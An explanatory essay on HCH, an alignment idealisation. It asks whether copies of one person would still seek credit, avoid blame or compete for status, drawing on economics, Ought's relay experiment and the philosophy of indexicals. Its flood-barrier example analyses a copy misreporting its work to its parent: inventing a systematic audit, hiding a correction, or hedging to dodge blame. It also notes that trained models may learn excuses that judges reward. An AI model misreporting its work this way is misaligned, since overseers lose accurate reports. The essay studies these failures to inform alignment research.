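# Credit-seeking, blame avoidance and status competition among copies of one person in HCH

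## How HCH works and what its copies share

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised procedure for answering questions. A person receives a question, thinks about it for a limited time, and may ask smaller questions of copies of himself, who may consult further copies in the same way. Paul Christiano named the procedure in *Humans consulting HCH* (2016) and called the person Hugh. Christiano works on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what the people running them want. Nobody can run HCH, because it needs exact copies of a person and, in its pure form, infinitely many of them. Researchers use it as a standard for systems that people could build.

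HCH is structured like a large organisation, in which a head delegates to subordinates, who delegate further and report back up. Organisations of ordinary people often do worse than their members' abilities would suggest, partly because members claim credit, dodge blame and compete for rank. In HCH, copies of one man, Hugh, fill every post, and in the simplest version each copy works on only one question. It is not obvious whether these motives would persist there. If Hugh has them, every copy starts out with them, but a copy has no colleagues with different backgrounds, and perhaps no future in which a reputation would be useful.

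### From one question to a tree

In Christiano's definition Hugh has a question-answering machine at his side. Whatever question he puts to it, the machine returns exactly what Hugh would have answered if he had received that question and had the same machine to consult. The circularity is deliberate. Write H(q, M) for the answer that Hugh gives to question q when he can consult machine M. HCH is then a machine M for which

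M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q.

The machine could answer a question q by running a copy of Hugh on q. That copy would also have a machine, which would run more copies, so this way of getting answers involves many copies of Hugh, although the equation does not mention them.

Suppose a city asks Hugh whether to build a flood barrier, and every copy gets an hour of working time. An hour is too short for the whole question, so Hugh spends part of it deciding what he needs to know. He then asks what the barrier would cost, how often the river would flood the city without it, and what else the city could do, sending each subquestion to a fresh copy. Hugh is the parent of these three copies, and they are his children and each other's siblings. The time they spend working doesn't count toward his hour. The copy working on cost may ask its own children about steel prices or maintenance. When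 the answers come back, Hugh reads them, uses the rest of his hour to weigh them, and writes his reply to the city. He sees the text of each answer but not how the child spent its time.

Whether the recursion ends depends on how Hugh works. If each copy answers what it can and splits the rest into smaller questions, every branch reaches a copy that needs no help. If Hugh forwards each question unchanged, the recursion never ends and no copy answers it. In that case H(q, M) = M(q), so any machine satisfies the equation. Even with a more sensible Hugh, the equation may have odd solutions, such as a machine that returns a text so persuasive that every copy who reads it passes it on.

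A limit on depth removes the ambiguity. Let M₀(q) be Hugh's answer without help, and let Mₙ(q) = H(q, Mₙ₋₁). Each machine is then defined by the one before it, and the copies at the bottom have to answer alone. A budget of steps also works. The first copy gets a fixed number of steps and gives some of them to each child along with the question. A copy that runs out must reply at once, even if it can only report that it ran out.

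In the discussion under his post, Christiano considered a tree with ten levels, in which each copy asks ten questions and works for a day. That works out to about 1.1 billion copies and three million years of work in total, though no copy works for longer than a day. He guessed that such a tree was roughly capable of getting from no calculus to general relativity. He thought this depended on the human, assumed a somewhat stronger version of the procedure, and said that most people were less optimistic.

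*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Alex Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable summary of his views, gives a more general argument for the power of the tree. A copy can write down its partial progress and ask another copy to continue, so a chain of copies can do the work of one person thinking for a very long time. If the tree can stand in for one such person, it can stand in for a team, then for teams of teams, and so for a corporation or an economy the size of America's. Zhu's argument is about capability, but a tree that can reproduce a corporation's output might also reproduce some of its office politics, depending on what the copies want.

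### Copies that answer once and copies that stay on

Every copy in the basic version of HCH is a single-question copy, which receives one question, returns one answer and never runs again. According to *Epistemology of HCH*, an essay on the different ways researchers use the idea, the basic version is now called "weak HCH" because Christiano later extended it. In strong HCH, as Zhu describes it, the copies can also communicate with each other directly and can read and write a shared memory. A message may contain pointers, which let the recipient reach a particular document or copy. A parent can keep a pointer to a child and later ask it a second question.

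Zhu adds that most people who write "HCH" mean the weak version, while Christiano means the strong one. People who disagree about the copies' incentives may therefore be thinking of different versions.

The extension is meant to make HCH more capable. A Hugh who knows no calculus would have trouble designing a rocket in weak HCH, because no copy lasts long enough to learn what it needs. Zhu thinks strong HCH could do it, because knowledge would build up in the shared memory while the copies acted as workers, much like ants in a colony. He says he is somewhat confused about how this would work in detail.

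The extension changes a good deal about credit and blame. A copy that answers only one question never learns what happened to its answer, but one that its parent can call again may have to defend what it wrote. A shared memory could also record who wrote what. At the extreme, a parent could put every question to the same child, making the child's role similar to a job.

In an in-between arrangement, asking a copy a question produces an answer and a later state of the copy, while leaving the original state unchanged. After the flood copy answers, its later state remembers giving the answer, but the saved earlier state does not. A parent who doubts the answer can question the later state about it, or start again from the earlier state, which has no previous answer to defend.

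### The ideal and its imitations

HCH matters to alignment because it describes the kind of answers people would like from an AI system, ones that follow the judgement of a person they trust and are better than that person could produce alone. Christiano offered it as the most precise account he had of "a human's enlightened judgment". According to *Epistemology of HCH*, it is mainly used as an ideal of how a question-answerer aligned with a given person should behave, and as the aim of two training schemes. In iterated distillation and amplification, many copies of a model work on a question together (amplification), developers use the group's work to help train a faster model (distillation), and the cycle repeats. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a human judges. A model that imitates Hugh is easy to copy, so a laboratory could at least approximate a tree of such models.

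An exact copy of Hugh has all his traits, including his vanity, while a trained imitation's traits depend on its training. A second version of *Humans consulting HCH*, on the website Arbital, defines several trainable variants. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what humans would answer when consulting HCHᴾ. Developers could build towards it in rounds, first training P to predict Hugh alone, then Hugh with the first model to consult, and so on. A reader commenting under Christiano's post points out that every round needs its own training process, so reaching the limit would take infinitely many. In max-HCHᴬ, a learning algorithm A instead looks for the output that gets the highest score from humans consulting max-HCHᴬ.

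A model that predicts Hugh's answers well will reproduce his excuses if the answers it learned from contain them. Training a model to maximise scores from human judges doesn't specifically teach it Hugh's habits, but the model will still produce excuses if the judges score them well, whether or not anything inside it resembles a wish to look good.

Zhu warns against picturing the trained systems as people in boxes, although he uses that picture himself to explain weak HCH. The thing in the box should be a "corrigible" assistant, roughly one that is very cautious about whether it is really helping and checks with its overseer when unsure. Distilled models need not think in anything like a tree. Zhu also accepts that imitation could lose many small details, and says that most of the assurance in Christiano's programme comes from another kind of training, in which overseers reward and punish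 the model and question it about its reasoning. So a conclusion about Hugh's exact copies applies to a trained system only as far as training preserved the trait in question, which someone would have to check for each trait.

### Same man, different question

At the moment of copying, the copies are alike in every way that could matter. They have the same memories, character, values, abilities, gaps in ability and work habits. They respect the same people and find the same things embarrassing. They also start in whatever mood Hugh was in.

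Three things then set the copies apart. The first is the question each one receives. The second is its position in the tree, which includes who asked, which siblings exist and how much of the budget is left. A copy knows its position only if its parent mentions it. Hugh could send the flood question by itself, or attach the city's original question and a note on what the other two copies are doing.

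The last difference is what each copy has experienced since copying. In the flood case this is an hour at most, but that is long enough for one copy to know things another doesn't. The flood copy has read river records that the cost copy has never seen. It also knows how carefully it read them, which its parent does not.

Because the copies are alike, they share blind spots. If Hugh's response is fully determined by the question and his starting state, a second copy asked the same question in the same words will return the same answer, mistakes included. To get a real check, the parent has to change something, for instance by giving a new copy the first answer and asking what is wrong with it.

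A shared character also doesn't guarantee that the copies care about the question they are asked. *Epistemology of HCH* takes up Joe Collman's argument about debate that a judge who wants what is best for the world may prefer valuable information on another subject to the best answer to the question. In HCH, an altruistic copy asked for a flood estimate might send up a cure for a cancer instead, if it happened to see one. Its siblings would have done the same in its place, so the copies aren't rivals, but the city still lacks its estimate. Alignment researchers disagree about whether copies with the same character also have the same interests.

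### The last ten minutes of the flood copy

In the flood case, using invented figures, the cost copy finds that the barrier would cost 1 billion over a century. The alternatives copy finds that higher embankments would cost 700 million and prevent half of all flood damage. The flood copy drafts an answer from the city's river gauge, estimating one severe flood in a hundred years, causing 500 million in damage. On that estimate the city should build nothing, since even a perfect barrier would cost twice what it saved.

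With ten minutes of its hour left, the flood copy learns from a maintenance note that engineers moved the gauge in 1987 and that all the earlier readings are too low. A rough correction gives a severe flood every 25 years, or four in a century, with 2 billion in total damage. The barrier now saves twice its cost and is a better option than the embankments.

A copy that hastily corrects a figure could report both the original and corrected figures, explain how it found the error, admit that the correction is hasty and suggest that another copy check it. Its parent could then do proper credit assignment, working out which contributions made the result good or bad and so how far to rely on each.

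Credit bending means distorting credit assignment so that one's own contribution looks better than it was. For example, the flood copy might get the corrected figure by stumbling on a note, but tell its parent that the figure came from a systematic audit of the gauge records. The figure may well be right, but the parent now believes that somebody has audited the records, and will not ask anyone to do it.

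Blame avoidance means acting or reporting so that others blame a failure on someone else or on nobody. The flood copy might keep its draft, leave out the note and write that the estimate rests on the official record, so that the record is blamed if the city floods. Or it might answer "between once in 25 and once in 100 years, depending on the data", which is hard to prove wrong and leaves the parent unable to decide. A copy that had honestly tried and failed to choose between the two figures could send the same answer, so the wording alone does not reveal the motive.

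A status motive is a wish to rank high, either in the eyes of others or in one's own comparison with them. Suppose the flood copy knows about its two siblings. It could ask a child to check the correction, but it doesn't, because it would then be the one that needed help at the last moment. This can happen even if nobody else notices, as long as the copy minds having made a slip that it imagines the other two did not make.

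Bad answers also arise without any of these motives. The flood copy may run out of time with the old draft still on the page, and how hard it tries may depend on what it thinks about ceasing to exist when its ten minutes end. Zhu gives a case in which well-meaning agents fail together without seeking credit. Their operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue, and one group proposes more views as a subgoal. A second group, which does not know what the views are for, competently delivers them by counting each one three times, so the operator gets a worthless number.

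## The argument that identical copies have no reason to compete

The case for expecting less office politics in HCH runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisations fail largely because their members have different interests.
2. Members with different interests distort credit assignment, since each gains when the others overrate his work.
3. Copies of one person have the same interests.
4. So the distortion disappears in HCH, and with it much of what makes organisations fail.

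Researchers who defend this reasoning differ on how far they take it. Joe Collman claims only that the copies share all their non-selfish values, so that to the extent they are trying to achieve something in the world, they are all trying to achieve the same thing. His claim does not cover what each copy might want for itself. Collman also thinks that conflicts among one person's values would probably cause trouble, though choosing the right person might avoid it.

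Most of the dispute is about the first step, particularly how well an organisation would work if its members' interests did not conflict.

### What economics says about conflicting interests

Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI alignment, bases the argument on economics. Economists have models that explain why people work in large hierarchical firms instead of selling their work on the open market, and why some worthwhile trades never happen. Dai says that all these models depend on the participants having different interests or values. If everyone wanted the same thing, all or most of the inefficiencies would disappear, including most "transaction costs", roughly the money and effort needed to arrange and enforce a deal. The models would then no longer explain why anyone needs a hierarchy or why monopolies do harm.

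*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) explains the monopoly case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm is the only seller of a pump that costs 3 to make. One buyer would pay up to 10 for it and another up to 6. If the firm has to set a single price, it earns 7 by charging 10 and selling one pump, but only 6 by charging 6 and selling two. It therefore charges 10, and the second buyer goes without, although the pump is worth twice as much to him as it costs to make. The firm would rather charge each buyer slightly less than the pump is worth to him, but if it asked them for that figure, both would understate it. If the buyers and the firm all wanted the same thing, the buyers would answer honestly.

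A parent in HCH that has a limited budget to divide among its children can ask each child how much an extra hour would improve its answer. If the argument is right, the children, unlike most heads of department in an ordinary firm, have no reason to exaggerate.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai argues that companies run by copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, could grow much larger than today's because the copies would have the same values, or nearly so. He also discusses copies that are all aligned to a single person, which is closer to HCH. A reader pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made much the same argument in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom is more cautious, writing that such a system might avoid a sizeable part of the inefficiency that comes from workers having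 their own preferences.

*Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015), a survey of organisational failure, gives some support to Dai's reading of economics. It distinguishes incentive problems, in which members do not want to act in the organisation's interest, from bounded rationality problems, in which they may want to but lack the information or time to work out how, or cannot make themselves understood. Incentive problems take up most of the survey. One example is the FBI before the attacks of September 2001. A field agent could pursue leads on his own cases or work with others to look for wider patterns. Organisations can generally measure and reward individual work more easily than joint work, so agents drifted towards their own cases and the search for patterns suffered. An agent who cared only about preventing attacks would have had less reason to do so.

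However, the space a survey gives to a problem is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Garicano and Rayo say their cases are parables rather than direct evidence of causes, and acknowledge the risk of having picked cases that fit. Some of the failures they describe also don't require conflicting interests. Some mergers go badly because the two workforces use incompatible internal languages, and in another example an organisation puts someone in a post that doesn't suit his abilities.

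Copies of Hugh would avoid the language problem, since they all use words the same way. The problem of talent is worse for them, because an ordinary organisation can look for a hydrologist to estimate floods, but HCH has only Hugh. Dai describes this trade-off for software emulations of human brains. An organisation probably can't have both identical values and the best emulation for each task, because choosing the best for each task gives it workers whose values differ and who then have to coordinate.

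Members who agree with each other may also fail the organisation together. Garicano and Rayo model a subordinate who hides compromising information from his boss to protect the boss from the consequences of knowing it. The subordinate and the boss are on the same side, but the decision is still less well informed.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, takes a position close to Dai's. He hopes that the agents in a trained version of HCH would try to do their task and lack most other human wants. But even if they had human desires, he says, being identical would help a lot because they would have less politics, though he doesn't claim they would have none.

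Shah was more doubtful when he and Dai discussed the matter in 2019. In his experience of large companies, the difficulty was that the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company. Dai suggested calling such difficulties "coordination costs that are unrelated to value differences". By the end, Shah was more convinced that principal-agent problems, which arise when someone acts for another person without fully sharing that person's interests, were significantly larger than these costs. Dai still had some doubt because the economist Robin Hanson had written that even people with perfectly matching values might coordinate quite poorly. Dai asked Hanson what the other obstacles to coordination were but got no answer.

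Dai defends the shared-interest argument but says he is pretty sceptical of HCH overall, for this and other reasons. He complains that HCH's critics are too confident that the failures of human organisations will carry over, and have not explained why they should.

### A team with one payoff

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams, a standard economic model of a group with no conflict of interest. All the members have the same payoff but different information. Garicano and Rayo rightly cite Marschak and Radner's 1972 book among the sources on bounded rationality, because a team in this sense has no incentive problems.

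Let x be the true state of the world. Member i observes a signal sᵢ and uses a rule dᵢ to choose an action aᵢ = dᵢ(sᵢ). Every member receives the same payoff, u(a₁, …, aₙ, x), and the team's problem is to choose the rules that maximize the expected value of u. In HCH, a copy's signal is its question and whatever it reads, and its action is the answer it writes. The copies are a team if they care only about the quality of the final answer.

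A simplified version of the flood case shows what can still go wrong. Suppose there will be either one or four severe floods in the next century, and Hugh considers the two equally likely. As before, each flood does 500 million in damage, and a barrier that stops all of it costs 1 billion. Embankments are never the cheapest option at these prices, so they can be left out. With perfect information, the city would build nothing if one flood was coming, and lose 500 million. If four were coming, it would build the barrier and spend 1 billion. The average cost is 750 million.

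The parent asks the flood copy, which reads the river records correctly 80% of the time and honestly reports what it finds. The parent does best to act on the report. When the report is wrong, the city either builds a barrier it does not need, which wastes 500 million, or goes without one and suffers four floods, which costs 1 billion more than building would have. These mistakes add an average of 150 million to the cost under perfect information, bringing the city's average cost to 900 million.

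The flood copy cannot improve on this by lying. If its reading shows one flood and it reports four, the expected cost rises from 800 million to 1 billion. If its reading shows four and it reports one, the expected cost rises from 1 billion to 1.7 billion. Either lie would hurt the copy too, because it has no payoff apart from the city's. The 150 million is due entirely to imperfect records.

The flood copy might also fear being blamed for saying "one flood" if four then come, while nobody will ever blame it for a needless barrier. If that fear is strong enough, it says "four" whatever the records show. The parent learns nothing from the answer, and the city always builds the barrier. Blame avoidance adds another 100 million to the average cost, bringing it to 1 billion.

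If the shared-interest argument is right, it rules out the 100 million loss but not the 150 million loss. With other figures, either loss could be larger. Dai and his critics disagree largely about which is larger in real organisations and which would be larger in HCH.

### Finding out what worked

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has worked at several startups, thinks that missing information matters at least as much as conflicting interests. He says that most people in bureaucracies are decent and trying to help, and that bureaucracies fail anyway. He made part of this case in a deliberately one-sided piece and warned that his considered opinions are usually kinder, but he defended the main point at length in the discussion that followed.

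Wentworth had read some of the same economics as Dai, and came to think that the difficulty of credit assignment was a major limit on what organisations can do. Economists usually treat credit assignment as a way to give people incentives, and a group with a single goal would not need it for that. But a group also needs it to learn which of its parts are working, and Wentworth suspects this use is at least as important.

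The flood case can show the difference. Suppose the cost copy, while looking up what barriers cost to maintain, finds the note about the river gauge that engineers moved in 1987. The note has nothing to do with maintenance costs, and the cost copy doesn't know that another copy is relying on the gauge, so it leaves the note out. The flood copy never sees the note and reports one flood a century, so the city builds nothing and the river floods.

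Both children did honest work, and neither gained anything from the mistake. A later copy investigating it would have trouble deciding which contribution was at fault. The flood copy trusted an official record, and the cost copy answered the question it was asked. Perhaps the parent should have divided the work differently, but it could hardly have known that in advance.

Wentworth also argues, more generally, that people are bad at finding new ways to split a problem into parts that fit together neatly, so good splits are scarce, and that it is hard to judge someone's work on a specialised question without already knowing something about the subject. A parent asks about floods because it does not know about them, so it will struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one. Both problems apply here even if no one wants credit.

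Dai had come close to the same difficulty in his exchange with Shah. He proposed dealing with the complexity of a large company's plan through an arrangement Hanson had described, in which each division works like a separate company and the head steps in only on the rare occasions when coordination would be worthwhile. Each division could keep its own accounts, so that the head could close one that lost money. But a division that loses money might still be worth keeping because it helps the others, and Dai admitted that this might be tricky to judge. Judging it is a problem of credit assignment, which remains even if every division wants the same thing.

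Dai replied to Wentworth that everyone in human institutions has an incentive to bend credit assignment in their own favour. Credit assignment might still be hard without that incentive, he said, but he questioned how anyone could know this from observing institutions where the incentive is always present. He wanted to hear instead about any theory or model Wentworth had showing that HCH would have the problem.

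Wentworth answered with examples of organisations in which the incentive is weak. At most of the startups he had worked at, which had about 20 people, employees generally seemed to share the company's goals and weren't trying to game the credit. He thought the same was true of the alignment research community at the time, and probably of many small and medium-sized non-profits. He acknowledged that people still distort credit to some extent by reflex. Yet even with this weak incentive, the startups had plenty of coordination problems.

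This is a reasonable answer to Dai's question, though it rests on one person's impression of his colleagues. It suggests that an organisation can have plenty of trouble without much credit-seeking. To compare the two causes, we would also need to know how much more trouble the same startup would have had with a few determined credit-seekers. Wentworth says it is hard for an organisation to get very big without letting in some "credit monsters", so his examples are all of modest size, while HCH is enormous. But a tree made up of Hughs can grow without letting in anyone else.

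Startup employees differ from one another in training, knowledge and assumptions as well as interests, and some of their coordination problems surely come from that. Copies start out with the same training and assumptions. But employees can talk to each other all day for years, while a copy in the basic version of HCH gets an hour to answer one question. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

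*Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* gives a reason to worry about size in particular. People evolved to coordinate in small groups that talked face to face, and large-scale coordination problems became part of everyday life only once long-distance communication was cheap. One common type is a matching problem. For example, people who make doilies know that some customers want them, but not who those customers are. The copy holding the note about the gauge was in a worse position, because it did not know that another copy needed the note.

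### Prices among people who trust each other

If credit assignment is partly about information, then groups whose members trust each other should sometimes use the tools that economists associate with self-interest, and Wentworth thinks they do. Prices show how much others value something, and he argues that even a group with one shared goal would find them an efficient way to allocate its resources. He was struck that economists use conflicting goals to explain prices, when the need for prices does not seem to depend on such conflict.

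The idea is old. Garicano and Rayo point out that one of Friedrich Hayek's arguments for markets in 1945 was that nobody can get all the local knowledge in an economy to a central planner. Wentworth accepts that economists talk about this but says he doesn't usually see it in their mathematics.

Ben Pace, who works at Lightcone, gave two examples from his own life. Early in the covid pandemic, the people in his group house spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then replaced the rules with a tax. Housemates could do as they liked if they estimated the risk in "microcovids", each a one-in-a-million chance of infection, and paid the house a dollar for each one. To set the rate, they added up the expected harm of an infection to each housemate. Pace says the tax saved them a great deal of negotiation, even though they trusted one another to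 be completely honest about their exposures.

His second example is from the Lightcone team. When one member wants another to stay late for a meeting or move to a different desk, someone often names a price, and the change happens only if both agree. Pace thinks they do this because the person asking can't easily tell how much the request will inconvenience the other, not because they have different goals. Sometimes he has been sure that a request was worthwhile, and then the other person named a much higher price than he expected because of a drawback he hadn't known about.

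The team example supports Wentworth's point better than the house example does. In the house, the person who went out enjoyed the visit while everyone shared the risk. The tax may have worked partly because it made people pay for the risk they imposed on others, which is a standard remedy for conflicting interests. Between colleagues who want the same project to succeed, a price mostly conveys information, although even their interests presumably conflict somewhat, since each would rather be home for dinner.

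Pace concluded that if Dai believed self-interested distortion is the main reason credit assignment is hard, Dai was wrong, but he was not sure that the whole dispute depended on this. Dai did not dispute that prices are useful. He added that when people's interests differ, each of them also has a reason to distort the price, and some trades that would have benefited both sides do not happen. Again there are two losses, one from not knowing and one from misreporting, and the examples do not show their relative size.

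### Unlimited free labour

Dai also replied that working out how much an action burdens someone else may be detailed and laborious, but that this need not be a big problem for HCH, which in theory has an infinite tree of free labour. Unlike a real organisation, which has to economise on people, a tree of copies can add as many coordinators as it needs. Dai asked why shared values and infinite free labour together would still not be enough to overcome the problems of human organisations.

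Whether more copies help depends on what information they have. In the simplified flood case, the flood copy's reading was wrong one time in five. Two more copies with the same records and the same question may well repeat the mistake, which leaves the city's average cost at 900 million. Suppose instead that the parent has three sources, each right 80% of the time, whose errors are independent, and gives one to each copy. If the parent follows the majority, it is wrong only about 10% of the time, and the average cost falls to 828 million.

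Extra labour would help with some things. One copy could spend its whole hour looking for reasons to doubt the river gauge, and another could read through the maintenance notes. One participant in the debate suggested that 90% or even 99% of the work in such a tree might go into checking, training and designing better procedures, a larger share than most human projects could spare. But copies would have to do that work too, and it might be no easier than answering the original question.

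Extra copies also do not give any parent more time to read. Hugh, at the top, has one hour however many copies work below him. He can ask other copies to compare and summarise the reports, but then he has to judge the summary, again without knowing much about floods. Strong HCH helps somewhat, because a parent can go back to a child and question it, but questioning the child uses part of the same hour.

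Shah pointed to a different advantage of using the same agent throughout. An organisation of people has to teach its procedures to every employee, so the work grows with the number of staff. If every position uses the same AI model, the designers need to work out and teach a procedure only once, so they can make it much more elaborate. Wentworth accepted this point and added that if HCH depended on it, proposals ought to make it more central and researchers ought to make testing it on people a high priority.

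Shah and Wentworth have both imagined organisations made up of copies of themselves. Shah thinks a coalition of Rohins would do much better than one Rohin, provided they had time to get used to a procedure and adapt it. Wentworth thinks a small team of Johns would do far better than he does alone, and that a larger group would be basically fine, mainly because it wouldn't end up using very many Johns. He distrusts such intuitions, including his own. He expects that most people believe a bureaucracy of themselves would work better than existing ones, and that most of them are probably wrong.

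### Ought's relay experiment

Ought, an AI alignment research non-profit, tested a related idea on real people. It studied "factored cognition", which means breaking complicated thinking into small pieces that people can work on without knowing the whole task. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes two web apps for this work. Mosaic was for recursive question-answering, which is close to the structure of HCH. Relay was for a short exploratory project to see how people would break up problems if nobody imposed that structure on them.

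The relay ran from September to November 2018. The players worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing programs. The first player had ten minutes to work on a problem, writing notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A new player who had not seen any of the work then took over both for another ten minutes. The chain ended when someone computed the right answer, which Project Euler could check automatically. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

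The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work and solved four. On one problem, players quickly built on earlier players' work and reached the right answer. On another, their answer was wrong by only one part in a hundred million. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours in total on one problem. They made substantial progress but did not solve it, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code, which was still there when the last player finished. The problem was so large and complex that players had trouble finding the mistake in ten minutes.

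Four out of 40 is a better result than it sounds. The 48 hours averaged 72 minutes per problem, and a single player might have needed longer on the harder ones. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Ought did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on problems like these. It added that players might improve with practice.

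Wentworth treats the experiment as a clear failure. A participant told him that the notes were mostly useless, that players kept repeating each other's work, and that eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. That may well have happened in some chains, but Ought's account is more mixed and includes the chain in which players did build on each other's work.

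The experiment provides only limited evidence about motives. Ought's account mentions no prize or ranking for individual players, and nobody had an obvious reason to hide a mistake from the next person. The group therefore struggled even though its members had little to gain from claiming credit or shifting blame. But Ought did not measure what the players wanted. Some may have wanted to be the one who solved the problem, and this would not necessarily be clear from the notes. Ought also did not compare this group with one whose members were competing, so we cannot tell from the results how much worse competition would have made things.

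The players were also different people, and they worked in a line rather than a tree. Each inherited everything that earlier players had written, whereas a child in HCH may receive a short, self-contained question. Catching up may therefore have taken longer in the relay than it would in HCH. One player recalled starting with a ten-page document that had no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left him a definite task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that he could do without understanding the whole problem.

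The same player said the relay felt a lot like collaborating with himself across time, as when he returned to a project without having taken the right notes. Ben Goldhaber, who led the experiment, compared it to returning to his own work after a week away. Neither case involves a rival to impress, but the person returning still has to work out what he had been doing. Before anyone played, Shah predicted that a hard problem would take the relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone, because explaining things is difficult. He expected explaining to be hard even between two copies of himself, if one knew the answer and the other did not.

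## Motives about oneself and whether copying preserves them

The shared-interest argument depends on the claim that copies of one person have the same interests. This claim can fail for motives about oneself, even though copying Hugh copies everything he wants. If Hugh wants credit for himself, each copy wants credit for itself. The copies could describe this want in exactly the same words, but each would want the credit to go to a different copy, and they may not all be able to have it.

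Philosophers have studied this difference through indexicals, which are words such as "I", "here" and "now" that refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when.

### Beliefs about which one I am

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Eventually Perry realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to deal with it. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped because he came to believe "I am making a mess".

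Perry argues that no name or description can replace "I" in this explanation. The belief that John Perry was making a mess would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry. In another version of the story, he sees the culprit in a mirror and doesn't recognise himself. He correctly believes that the man he sees is making a mess, but this belief makes him walk faster to catch up.

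Two people can agree about the world but disagree about their own place in it. Perry imagines two lost campers who would mark all the same sentences in a guidebook as true but disagree about where they are. He concludes that we must distinguish the state a believer is in from what he believes. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same state, and each will look in his own cart, but each has a belief about himself, so their beliefs are about different people.

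David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gives a more extreme case. Two gods live in the same world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every fact about the world, but neither knows which god he is. Since the gods have no facts about the world left to learn, Lewis treats believing something as ascribing a property to oneself. The god on the tallest mountain would learn something by ascribing to himself the property of living there.

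Copies of Hugh can usually tell which one they are, because each can read its own question. Suppose the parent sends its three children the same log, which records that the flood copy found the 1987 note about the river gauge and that the cost copy overlooked it. The children now agree on the facts, but the flood copy may still feel pleased and the cost copy embarrassed, because each also knows which copy it is.

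Some philosophers think that Perry's discovery has little to do with "I". *De Se Attitudes and Action* (Ninan 2019) discusses an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who retell the supermarket story with Superman. A shopper looks for Clark Kent to tell him he is making a mess, keeps passing Superman, and acts only when he learns that Superman is Clark Kent. As in Perry's story, the change in belief explains the change in behaviour, but the new belief isn't about the shopper himself.

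Ninan accepts this criticism of the supermarket case and turns to another of Perry's examples. A bear is chasing Al, and his companion Betty sees it. Both know what is happening, both want the bear to leave, and neither is confused about who anyone is. Al has reason to roll up in a ball, while in Perry's original telling the other person runs for help. This is closer to HCH, where the copies' motives can differ even if no copy is confused about identity. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still maintains that essential indexicals exist, at least in the sense he meant.

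### Wanting the same thing in the same words

Lewis extends his account to desire. The two gods find their world very good, so each wants to live in exactly that world. Neither cares much which of the two he is. If one of them started to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have an extra desire, but his view of how the world should be would not have changed. If both wanted this, only one could be satisfied.

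Lewis compares a saintly crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, with a snob, who would like to live in a better part of town. Both want to live somewhere good, but if the crusader gets his wish, so does every other crusader in that world, whereas the better part of town has a limited number of houses.

According to Lewis, decision theory needs very little change to include desires like the snob's. It has to assign values to being a particular individual in a world, instead of only to whole worlds. Let u(w, i) be the value that someone with Hugh's character puts on being individual i in world w. The copies share the function u because they share a character. But each copy knows which one it is, so the flood copy compares worlds by u(w, flood) and the cost copy by u(w, cost). Their interests agree only if these rank the available worlds in the same order.

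Suppose the parent credits the flood copy with the decisive contribution in world A and the cost copy in world B. If Hugh cares only about being the one who gets the credit, then

u(A, flood) = 1 and u(B, flood) = 0, but u(A, cost) = 0 and u(B, cost) = 1.

The copies have the same values in the sense that they use the same function, but they have opposite preferences. If Hugh cares only about whether the city gets a correct answer, u(w, i) is the same for every i, and the copies can disagree only because they have different information.

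Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, makes the same point with two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. If each replaced "my country" with the country's name, they would no longer appear to share a creed. Armstrong finds that when people wake up without knowing which of several copies, or which of several awakenings, they are, what they should do depends on how they feel about the others. He says it is not obvious that someone who wakes on Monday, and will later forget doing so, would give up a chocolate so that her Tuesday self could have three.

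Joe Collman was therefore right to limit his claim to the copies' non-selfish values.

### One unit for me or two for the other copy

Wei Dai defends the shared-interest argument, but he also devised a case, found in the discussion of his post *Where do selfish values come from?*, in which copying brings an egoist into conflict with himself. The egoist is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the two copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy.

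Before the copying, the egoist would prefer that the chooser give the other copy 2 units rather than keep 1. For example, if he expects to wake up as either copy with equal probability, he will get 0.5 units on average if the chooser keeps and 1 if the chooser gives. After the copying, the chooser knows that it is the chooser. It gets 1 unit by keeping and nothing by giving, so it keeps. Its character hasn't changed, but "me" now refers to only one copy, when before the copying it covered both futures.

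Dai concludes that the egoist would want to turn himself into some other kind of agent before being copied. Hugh might likewise resolve, before entering HCH, that his copies will always give each other due credit. It is unclear how far this would bind them. Armstrong's theory includes the principle that agents can commit themselves to future decisions, but he makes an exception when the later copy has different preferences, and he notes that identical selfish copies do. The wish for credit alone would give the flood copy no reason to keep Hugh's resolution, but it might do so because it cares about keeping its word or because it expects the other copies to choose as it does.

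An egoist's behavior in this case depends on how his selfishness works, and Dai considers three possible designs in his post. Dai was puzzled that people seem to care more about themselves than about others, although nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain.

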